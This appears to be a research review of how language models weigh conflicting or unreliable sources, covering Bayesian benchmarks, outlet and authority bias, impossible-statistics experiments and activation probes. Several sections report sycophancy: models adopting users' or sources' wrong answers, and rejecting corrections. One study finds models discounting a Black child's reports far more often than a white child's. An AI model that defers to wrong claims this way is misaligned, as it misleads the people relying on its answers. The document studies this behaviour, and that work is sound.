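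If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that taking the tags into account helped the model answer other questions in the training data. In the experiments with warnings, taking the warning into account didn't help the model with any other document. An experimenter could test this explanation by adding a first stage of training on separate questions, whose answers contradict the documents with warnings and confirm those without, and then planting new claims with and without warnings. If the explanation is right, the model should now learn less from the documents with warnings.

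The number of documents could also hide an effect of source reliability. Suppose the odds against a claim are a million to one, and every document that supports it is independent evidence. If each document's source is right 51% of the time, each document multiplies the odds in favour by 0.51/0.49 ≈ 1.04, so the claim becomes more likely than not after 346 documents. If the sources are right 90% of the time, this takes only seven documents. After 40,000 documents, the claim would be almost certain in either case. Models don't learn this efficiently, and in Slocum and colleagues' experiments belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Repeating the swaps of institutions with about 2,000 documents would be a more sensitive test, because belief would still have room to rise or fall.

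It may also matter whether sources contradict each other. TechNews and BusinessNews described the same chatbots differently, so the model had to favour one of them. In synthetic document finetuning, all the new documents support the same claim, which conflicts only with what the model learned in pretraining. A closer comparison would attribute a claim to a respected institution in half of the documents and its denial to a discredited one in the other half, then swap the institutions and train a second model. *MAPLE* (2026) uses a related method for questions whose correct answer depends on location, and proposes extending it to different types of source, such as books and web pages.

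## Behavioural tests with conflicting or unreliable sources in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false documents, and it could recognise those documents as false when it read them in a prompt. Cues about a source may therefore have more influence next to the question than in training. Assistants that search the web depend on the influence of cues in the prompt, because they have to answer from the pages the search returns, and those pages often disagree.

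### What a rational reader would do

Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and a source says that the answer is B. The source is right with probability *r*, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the three wrong options. If B is correct, the source says B with probability *r*. If A is correct, it says B with probability (1 − *r*)/3. By Bayes' rule, the source's answer multiplies the odds of B against A by

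*r* ÷ [(1 − *r*)/3] = 3*r*/(1 − *r*)

The odds of B against C and against D change by the same factor. For a source that is right 90% of the time, the factor is 2.7/0.1 = 27. For a source that is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the factor is 1, so its answer should not change the reader's odds. If a source is right less than 25% of the time, its choice of B is evidence against B.

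The table shows what happens to a reader who starts out 70% sure of A and gives each of the other options 10%.

| Source's accuracy | Factor | New probability of A | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 19% | 75% |
| 50% | 3 | 58% | 25% |
| 25% | 1 | 70% | 10% |
| 10% | 1/3 | 75% | 4% |
| 0% | 0 | 78% | 0% |

A reader who was fairly confident of A should therefore switch to B when a source with 90% accuracy gives B, even if B later turns out to be wrong. The calculation assumes that the stated accuracy applies to this kind of question and that the source and the reader don't tend to make the same mistakes. The factor also depends on the number of options. With ten, it is 9*r*/(1 − *r*), so a source that is right only 20% of the time should raise the odds of its answer by a factor of 2.25.

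### Sources with a stated accuracy

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, with this benchmark. They sampled each model's answers to four-option questions hundreds of times, with and without a hint from a source, and measured the change in the log-odds of the suggested answer. They varied the source's stated accuracy from 0% to 100%.

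Qwen and Gemma both moved towards the suggested answer even when the source was right 25% or 0% of the time. As the source's declared accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the shift in log-odds should grow by 5.89, which multiplies the odds by about 360. It grew by 1.46 in Qwen, a factor of about 4, and by 0.40 in Gemma, a factor of 1.5.

The models could move away from an answer when a professor said outright that it was wrong, but they did not infer that an answer from a source that is always wrong must be wrong. A hint from "my dog" raised the odds of the suggested answer more than sevenfold, and a hint from a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still raised them by about half. The updates were the wrong size, but their form roughly followed Bayes' rule, since a hint changed the odds of the suggested answer and left the other options in nearly the same proportions to one another.

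Guo and colleagues suggest that training could cause this by rewarding models for following hints. When they rewarded a small transformer equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, it learned to follow both, although it still followed the informative source more. They couldn't check whether the same kind of training caused the behaviour in Qwen and Gemma.

Larger models vary widely in how often they defer to a source's wrong answer. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four of them on difficult exam questions in English and four Indian languages, with extended reasoning turned off where possible. They asked each question first without a hint, then with a statement that a source with a given accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the source's wrong one.

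| Model | 20% accurate | 50% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The models that switched answers least often did not necessarily judge the source best. Gemma switched most often when the source was 90% accurate, but it also responded most clearly to the source's accuracy. Qwen switched about as often for a poor source as for a good one, and GPT-5.4 rarely switched for either. Many of these questions have ten options, for which a 90% accurate source should multiply the odds of its answer by 81. GPT-5.4 got only 46% of the questions right without a hint, so its confidence in most of its answers was probably too low to justify keeping them. Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often models switch to the same wrong option when no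 source suggests it, so the smallest percentages may be noise.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested newer models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra). The models adopted a source's wrong answer more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than to the user's.

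These researchers also show that resistance to wrong claims is a poor measure on its own, because a model that rejects most suggestions can look discerning. Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong, so Opus 5's resistance also led it to reject corrections.

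Outside experiments, sources rarely come with a percentage for their reliability, so a reader has to judge them by their record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a log in which two fictional villagers each made 20 weekly forecasts of a river's level, choosing between two outcomes. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10 times. All six models trusted the better forecaster's new predictions more, by between 15.5 points out of 100 (Llama 3.3 70B) and 41.1 points (Qwen3.5 27B). A reader who relied only on the records and took them at face value would trust one villager 90% and the other 50%, a difference of 40 points.

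Five of the six models also gave more weight to the better forecaster's claims about hidden natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, but almost no extra weight when the same villager blamed spirits. The models can therefore infer a source's reliability from evidence in a prompt and apply that judgement only to certain subjects, at least when the evidence is laid out in a tidy table.

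### Types of source and the effect of repetition

*Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on fictional facts and sources, so that they could not rely on prior knowledge. Each model was given two tables about the same person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

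All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Eleven favoured both types of institution (government agencies and newspapers) over both types of individual (named people and social media users). Government agencies were the most favoured source overall. All the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Most models still picked an answer when they had the option to say that the question can't be answered, even though an invented source's name is weak evidence about an invented fact.

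Repetition overturned this ranking. The researchers paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media and varied how the social media claim appeared.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One table that names two users | 6 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |
| Two identical tables from different users | 34 points |

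A rational reader would treat a second independent user as new evidence and ignore a second copy from the same user. If each user is right half the time on a four-option question, one user's answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by 3, and two users giving the same answer multiply them by 9. The models instead responded strongly to repeated text, whoever it came from, but only slightly to a second name on the same table. Instructing the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. The tables contain nothing persuasive, such as fabricated statistics, which might sway a model further.

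In these experiments, a person's age and gender made little difference. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, found that personal descriptions had a much larger effect on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In their game, one urn contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees a chip from one of the urns, receives another participant's report of the colour of a second chip from the same urn, and has to judge which urn it is. The participant tells the truth 80% of the time, but this figure isn't in the prompt, so the model has to estimate it.

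If the red urn is 70% red and the blue urn is 70% blue, a report of "red" multiplies the odds of the red urn by

(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.62/0.38 ≈ 1.6

If the model instead puts the participant's reliability at 50%, the factor is 1 and the report has no effect. The models did this in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the participant. They did it in 17% of sessions for a white elementary-school boy and 77% for a Black one, often explaining that they were not using race or age in the assessment. When they did estimate reliability, they trusted Black participants slightly more than white ones. An audit that excluded the sessions where the models declined to estimate reliability would therefore miss that they disregarded the Black boy's reports far more often.

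A record of accuracy helped here too. In a 12-round version, the models learned after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, four of the five model configurations tested trusted Black and white participants with identical records almost equally.

### Named outlets

A model may have learned the reputations of real news outlets in pretraining. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Phi-4 and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Each model was shown pairs of news stories with the same content but attributed to different outlets, and was asked which story met higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences, which tended to be similar across models. The smallest models had weak preferences or none.

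These preferences depend on the subject. In a similar test with research papers, the models chose the paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. The preferences can also depend on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in 53% of those that used its social media handle.

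Khan and colleagues also used three real articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When they swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted with the names. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and continued to do so when those outlets' names appeared on right-leaning articles. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

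These tasks have no correct choice, so they can't show whether models favour outlets for being accurate. Ashkinaze and colleagues' benchmark, Learn2Discern, can, because it uses independent ratings of each outlet's reliability. Its questions have numerical answers, such as the percentage of Americans who held some opinion in 1973. The outlet's claim is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and the experimenters assign outlets to claims regardless of reliability.

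The main metric, source discernment, is the rank correlation between an outlet's reliability and how far the model moves from its first answer. It would be 1 if more reliable outlets always produced larger changes, and 0 if reliability made no difference. A second metric is the probability that, when two outlets make the same claim about the same question, the model moves further for the more reliable one. Chance level is 0.5.

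Over about 670,000 trials, 13 models scored between 0.019 and 0.06 on the first metric and 0.51 or 0.52 on the second. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, but both overall correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03).

The metrics probably understate any sensitivity the models have to an outlet's reliability. The correlation combines questions whose answers differ greatly in size, so a change from 2 million to 3 million counts as larger than a change from 20% to 60%, whichever outlet prompted it. The within-question comparison avoids this problem, but it counts a tie as half a success, and models kept their first answer in about 48% of trials. If 40% of pairs were ties and a model moved further for the better outlet in 55% of the others, it would score only 0.53.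 Even so, a strong effect is unlikely with scores this close to chance.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured truth discernment, the rank correlation between how much a model changes its answer and how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer. Scores ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Larger and newer models generally did better on truth discernment, but not on source discernment. The researchers suggest that better reasoning helps a model recognise an implausible claim, while judging an outlet requires specific knowledge that training may not supply.

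### Rating a source and using the rating

When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each outlet before revising their answers, the ratings were moderately accurate, correlating at 0.41 with the independent scores. Source discernment rose to 0.089, which is still low. It was 0.46 when measured against the models' own ratings instead of the independent scores.

The models therefore rated many outlets imperfectly and only partly followed their own ratings. But a score of 1 is not a realistic target, because even a perfectly rational reader would also adjust for how far the claim was from their first answer and how sure they were of that answer. The prompt also told the models to change their answers more for reliable sources, so the improvement may come from this instruction as much as from rating the outlets.

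*The SMeL Test* (2025) shows the same gap with whole documents. Researchers generated pages about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sites such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit, 4chan and a fan fiction archive, and labelled each with a web address. They told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the range of error rates across sites or pairs of sites.

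| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain when only an untrustworthy page has the answer | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Choose between a reliable page and a less reliable one | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Write a summary without using the less reliable page | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, usually chose the better of two pages, but it almost never rejected a bad page when no other page had an answer. All the models tested could identify the better sources when asked directly. For one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

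Differences in style may have made the choice between pages easier. GPT-4o's error rate averaged 20% on the generated pages but was 29% on real news articles, which paired Reuters with unreliable sites. In some of these cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but still answered "I don't know".

Asking models directly which sources they prefer also predicted their behaviour imperfectly in the other experiments. *Whose Facts Win?* compared stated and actual preferences in 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but significantly stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction. Khan and colleagues found that how closely stated and actual rankings agreed varied widely by model and type of source.

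One explanation is that models have a general tendency to adopt answers from the prompt, largely independent of what they know about sources. Shapira and colleagues found some evidence for this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They identified 1,000 weights that support agreement with mistaken users and set them to zero. The models then agreed with users less but also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools, while their general abilities stayed about the same. About a third of the 1,000 weights also appeared when the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. This suggests that the same weights help models follow both reliable and unreliable sources, but it doesn't explain why a model would fail to adjust the influence of those weights to its own rating of a source.

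Reasoning can narrow the gap by making a model write down its judgement before it answers. Reasoning models did better overall on all three SMeL tasks, though o3's results show that reasoning does not guarantee an improvement. More reasoning can also do harm. Arnold and colleagues found that the racial difference in discarded reports grew with reasoning effort.

### Why the studies disagree

Models rank sources clearly in one study and almost ignore reliability in another. Much of the difference comes from what the model has to decide. In the experiments with fictional tables, the two answers are equally plausible and the model has no prior knowledge of the subject, so the source's name is one of the few things that can affect its choice. These experiments also measure the answer probabilities directly, which reveals even small changes. In Learn2Discern, the model has already committed to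 a number, and a slight increase in trust may not change it.

The tests also differ in which sources they contrast. A government agency and an anonymous social media user are easy to tell apart by type. To distinguish two news sites, a model needs information about each one, and it may rely on how famous they are instead. A model can therefore favour institutions without reliably distinguishing accurate outlets from inaccurate ones.

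Learn2Discern's results may not depend much on how the prompt words the attribution. The basic prompt only reports what an outlet is supposed to have said, which a model could reasonably treat as hearsay. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that a web search had confirmed the attribution, and the results were similar.

Models differ in how they respond to a source's stated accuracy. Ravikiran and Vohra gave four models the same questions and hints, and Gemma 4 31B responded strongly to the stated accuracy while Qwen3 32B did not. Gemma 4 E2B did much worse in Guo and colleagues' study than Gemma 4 31B did in Ravikiran and Vohra's, possibly because it is smaller, but it also reasoned before answering, and the two studies used different questions and measures. Shapira and colleagues chose the wrong option that was most plausible according to another model,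 which is more likely to mislead a model than the randomly chosen options that Ravikiran and Vohra used. The percentages from these two studies are therefore not comparable, although both find that some models take stated accuracy into account.

### Training on conflicting sources

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions. They added a claim from the user, a claim from a document, or both, and made each claim either right or wrong. The document influenced answers more than the user did in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. Post-training strengthened the preference for documents, and in the Llama models it reversed an earlier preference for the user.

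Most of the models were "impressionable". On average, they accepted 78% to 90% of correct claims when their own answer was wrong, depending on the dataset and the type of source. But they kept a correct answer when given a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time. Finetuning on varied combinations of right and wrong claims from users and documents made models significantly better at separating helpful claims from harmful ones.

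This result is useful, but it is not evidence that the models learned to judge sources. In the tests, users and documents were each right in some prompts and wrong in others, so a model could not tell from the source label which claim to believe. It could improve by relying more on its own knowledge when that knowledge was good.

*Whose Facts Win?* finetuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not one of the tables appeared twice, and added a prompt about credibility. When a government agency's table conflicted with a repeated table from social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33 points to 7. The training examples had used only newspapers and named people, so the improvement carried over to new types of source. But the finetuning was meant to preserve the model's existing ranking of sources, whether or not that ranking was accurate.

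An experimenter could train a model to use reliability itself by giving it records like those of the two villagers, varying which source has the better record, and rewarding answers that follow that source. The test would then use new sources and new topics, including sources that do worse than chance.

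## Probing activations for signs of source quality

In several of the behavioural tests, models rated a source correctly, but their later answers did not reflect the rating. The answers alone can't show whether a model fails to represent the source's reliability as it processes the text, or represents it in its activations without this affecting the answer. Probes could help distinguish these cases, but few researchers have used them to study source quality, and most existing experiments rely on a handful of outlets, job titles or fixed texts.

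### Predicting truthfulness from the question

The earliest of these probes involved no named source. Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's first Llama model, and recorded its activations before it began to answer. An automatic judge labelled each answer as truthful or untruthful. Linear probes trained on half the questions predicted these labels for the other half, and their F1 peaked at about 65%, at layer 17.

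This score is modest. Alpaca answered 39% of one set of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, and at that rate random guessing would score about 51% on the weighted F1 that the paper reports. The probe's accuracy peaked at about 70%, but always predicting "untruthful" would be right 61% of the time. The signal does come from the question, though. Probes on the fixed instruction did no better than chance, and the score rose as the model read more of the question. Probing after the model had finished its answer improved the score only slightly.

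Joshi and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the model infers a persona from the question. The probe might instead have learned which topics Alpaca is bad at, so they also tested it within each of the six largest categories. It beat random guessing in five of them, so topic isn't the whole explanation. It did much better on economics than on stereotypes, which they think could mean there are many small clusters of truthful authors. That would weaken the case for a single persona covering every subject.

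A false presupposition could also produce the signal. The question "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" contains a false claim, which a model could detect without representing an author.

Later work supports a third explanation, that the probe measures how likely the model is to get a question right for any reason. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained similar probes on general trivia questions in *No Answer Needed* (2025), using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted correct answers on other knowledge tests, and did so better than the models' own statements of confidence. Personas explain little on trivia questions, because most have no popular myth as their wrong answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that activations recorded before the answer also predict how difficult people find a question.

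The persona and difficulty explanations overlap on TruthfulQA, because its questions are difficult precisely when many people repeat the same mistake. An experimenter could separate them by asking about the same fact in the style of a health agency and in the style of a conspiracy site, without a false premise in either version. If the probe's prediction and the model's answer both changed with the style, that would favour the persona explanation.

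### Four estimates and an impossible interval

The most thorough study, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), puts conflicting sources in the prompt and examines both behaviour and activations. It tests Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Each prompt is a workplace message thread in which four sources estimate the same quantity, and the model must give its own best estimate. In the venture capital version, a senior partner, a bank, a customer and an in-house analyst estimate a company's customer retention rate. Other versions concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

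Only the analyst's message changes in style. In this example, the analyst always puts retention at 75%.

| Presentation | What the analyst adds |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Nothing except a mention of a churn model |
| Sound method, no statistics | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for multiple comparisons |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
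| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% |
| Misapplied jargon, no statistics | A "heteroskedasticity adjustment" that doesn't suit the task |
| Misapplied jargon with a statistic | The same, with *R*² = 0.89 |

Pradhan and Goley measure how far the model relies on the analyst with an index:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

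If the analyst says 75% and the other three say 45%, 48% and 45%, the average of the other three is 46%. A model that answers 60% has a reliance of (60 − 46)/(75 − 46) ≈ 0.48. A score of 0 means the model's answer equals the others' average, and 1 means it equals the analyst's figure.

The narrow interval is impossible because of the sample size. With 2,400 accounts and 75% retention, the margin of error is about

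1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017

The interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval of 74.97–75.03% would require around 8 million accounts. In the marketing thread, the analyst reports a *p*-value of 0.00003 from a test that can't produce one below 0.00029. In the public health thread, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between two noisy measures of disease.

The models could often find these flaws when asked to review the analyst's message by itself. They criticised every message, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that identified the actual flaw. All six models identified the interval flaw in at least 95% of reviews. Five identified the correlation flaw in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. No model identified the *p*-value flaw in more than 23%.

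When the analyst disagreed with everyone else in the thread, describing a sound method made the models rely on the analyst much more, while misapplied jargon had little more effect than a bare claim. Adding valid statistics to the method increased reliance further, and adding impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further increase. For example, if reliance were 0.40 with the method alone and 0.50 with valid statistics, it would be about 0.47 with impossible ones.

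The 74% is an average over the three subjects, which differ considerably. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate. If all four had equal weight, each share would be 25%. These figures also include threads in which other sources agree with the analyst.

| Model | Retention: method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Disease: method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
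|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

On retention, where the flaw is easiest to see, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval almost no credit. But they still trusted the analyst as much as if there had been no interval, whereas a careful reader would trust someone less for reporting impossible numbers. On disease prevalence, all six models gave the analyst more weight with the suspicious correlation than with the valid one, even though five of them usually identified the problem in isolation. This is the clearest case of a model failing to use an ability it has. However, the flaw is less definite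 there, because Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for such a correlation at about 0.75 but also cite published values of up to 0.87, so 0.97 may be implausible but not impossible.

Written reasoning didn't solve the problem. In the retention threads, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the interval 12% to 29% of the time. Even when they did, they still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of cases. Opus once called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as the most rigorous and adopted it.

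### Suspicion or discrimination

Pradhan and Goley also added three instructions to the prompt. Telling the models to think critically changed little. In the second instruction, they told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and in the third, they gave a checklist of the kinds of flaw in the experiment. Each cell shows reliance when the statistics were impossible, then when they were valid.

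| Model | No added instruction | Verify the statistics | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |

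They conclude that prompting makes models more sceptical of all evidence rather than better at telling good evidence from bad. This is a good description of the instruction to verify, which reduced reliance on valid and impossible statistics by similar amounts in five of the six models. It is too harsh on the checklist, which widened the gap between reliance on valid and impossible statistics in every model, for example from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus. Even so, the checklist made Opus and Sonnet much less willing to accept valid evidence, and made Qwen and OLMo rely more on impossible statistics. It also requires someone to know in advance what the flaws will be.

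### Method and numbers inside the model

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on Qwen and OLMo activations at the last token of the prompt. Each probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of message. One probe contrasts sound method with misapplied jargon, and another contrasts valid with impossible statistics in messages with identical methods. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another. The table gives the average AUROC at layer 8 of 64.

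| Contrast in the thread | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method or misapplied jargon | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Statistics present or absent, with a sound method | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Valid or impossible statistics | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Probes for the style of sound methodology therefore transferred between professional subjects, but probes for the validity of the numbers did not. A small nonlinear probe did no better on validity. The signal for methodology was also weaker after the models had reasoned, at 0.64 in Qwen and 0.71 in OLMo.

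Several controls support the method result. The descriptions share few words across subjects. A classifier using only the density of technical terms averaged 0.33, because these terms are denser in the unsound messages on two subjects and in the sound message on the third. Removing the effect of prompt length lowered OLMo's score from 0.92 to 0.79, so length explains some but not most of the transfer.

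The experiment has essentially one description of a sound method and one of a misapplied method per subject, so the transfer result depends on three pairs of texts. The sound descriptions also name concrete data, such as 18 months of sales records or samples from eight wastewater plants, while the misapplied ones mostly name techniques, so the probe may detect concrete detail rather than good methodology.

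When the models saw only the analyst's message, probes for numerical validity scored an average of 0.87 in Qwen and 0.88 in OLMo, but this scoring treats a perfectly reversed ranking as perfect. Probes trained on disease prevalence ranked the statistics in the other two subjects exactly backwards. The ordinary AUROCs average only about 0.40 and 0.46, so even in this setting there was no common direction for numerical validity. The reversal might be due to decimal places, since the impossible retention and marketing statistics have unusually many, while the suspicious correlation has as many as the valid one.

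The activations still carried some information about the numbers in the thread. An OLMo probe trained and tested on retention threads separated the two intervals almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. But transfer between subjects fell to chance, so the probes found no general signal that a statistic was impossible.

### What the causal tests support

A decodable signal may have no effect on the answer, so Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing, mainly on Qwen. They added noise to the tokens that present the analyst's method and statistics, then restored the original activations at one layer and one part of the prompt at a time:

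recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The comparison uses the model's expected first digit for its estimate. If this is 7 on the clean prompt, 5 after adding noise and 6.5 after restoring one layer, the recovery is 0.75.

Restoring the analyst's wording had a large effect in the lower layers, and the last position in the prompt became more important from around layers 46 to 52. The curves were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics. The wording mattered most when nobody agreed with the analyst and had almost no effect once most sources did, although agreement also leaves the wording less room to change the estimate.

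These results are good evidence that the analyst's presentation influences the estimate through those activations. They don't show that the method direction is responsible, because tracing restores the whole activation. A direct test would delete that direction and check whether the model still favours sound method over jargon. The experiment also made the model answer without reasoning first, so it can't show how reasoning models reach their estimates, although the behaviour was similar with reasoning on and off.

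Post-training seems to strengthen the model's response to sound method without teaching it to check numbers. Across four stages of OLMo 3's post-training, the difference in reliance between sound method and jargon rose from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. Pradhan and Goley suggest that published statistics are almost always consistent, so models gain little from learning to check them.

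### Outlets, titles and authors

*Brand-as-Memory* probes most directly for an outlet's credibility, using models that accept images as well as text. It showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B screenshots of the same articles under eight newspaper mastheads and asked whether each was a credible source. It then trained a probe to predict how strongly the model favoured "yes". The probe explained up to 79% of the variation for outlets left out of its training, with the best result at layer 19. Copying activations between prompts shifted the model's answer when done at about layer 19 or later.

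An earlier version of the probe, which only classified outlets as high or low in credibility, scored perfectly even at layer 1 because it had learned to recognise the outlets' names. The later probe avoids this problem, but it predicts the model's own verdict, so it measures how credible the model rates an outlet rather than how accurate the outlet is. The model's verdicts mostly matched professional ratings, with a correlation of 0.88 over the eight outlets, but the model rated the *Daily Mail* as credible and the professional raters did not.

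The masthead influenced credibility about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's evidence did. As in the workplace threads, the model could assess that evidence when asked separately. Here, though, telling the model to ignore the outlet reduced the credibility gap between reputable and tabloid mastheads by 89%. A famous journalist's byline had almost no effect.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) looked for a general signal of authority by comparing a wrong answer from "the verified source" with the same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert. They found a direction in the activations for each. In GPT-OSS 20B, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the source by 77.5 percentage points and slightly increased agreement with the user. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the source by only 9.4 points. The two directions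 were less cleanly separated in OLMo 3.1, and no direction they tried reliably changed Gemma 4's behaviour.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found no such general direction in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*). The models followed a physician's wrong answers to medical questions more often than a first-year student's. For each question, the researchers computed how the physician's hint changed the activations. When they added that change to the activations for the same question without the hint, 63% to 82% of answers switched to the physician's choice. Adding the average change over all questions switched at most 7%, about as many as a random change did.

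The teams may disagree partly because they intervened at different layers. Joswin and colleagues used the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one. By that layer, the activations may mostly encode a particular option, such as B or D, and averaging over questions would cancel out that information. Kumar and Chopra intervened as early as layer 2 in one model.

In either case, the experiments vary the authority a source claims without giving evidence that the source deserves trust. Writing style may have a similar effect to a title. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) derived an "expertise" direction from correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high-school student, with no titles in the text. Subtracting this direction made models less susceptible to wrong answers from people with expert titles.

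Models can also encode whether a person or an AI wrote a text without using this information in their answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six open models and their post-trained versions could distinguish German texts by people from texts by AI. Probes separated the two well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked them backwards. Simple classifiers based on short word sequences also worked well, so the probes may have relied on surface features of the writing.

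### Style without a track record

None of these experiments gave sources different records of accuracy and then probed for the difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closest in their earlier work on artificial source tags, which did have such records, but with the standard word order their probes couldn't recover which tag had introduced an alias. Some of the workplace threads mention past performance, such as a surveillance network detecting the last outbreak two weeks late, but Pradhan and Goley group these remarks with disclosures of conflicts of interest. When the analyst was alone, remarks in this combined group changed reliance by 0.056 on average, compared with 0.445 for a sound method with valid statistics. The 0.056 average mixes favourable and unfavourable remarks, so it may hide larger effects in opposite directions.

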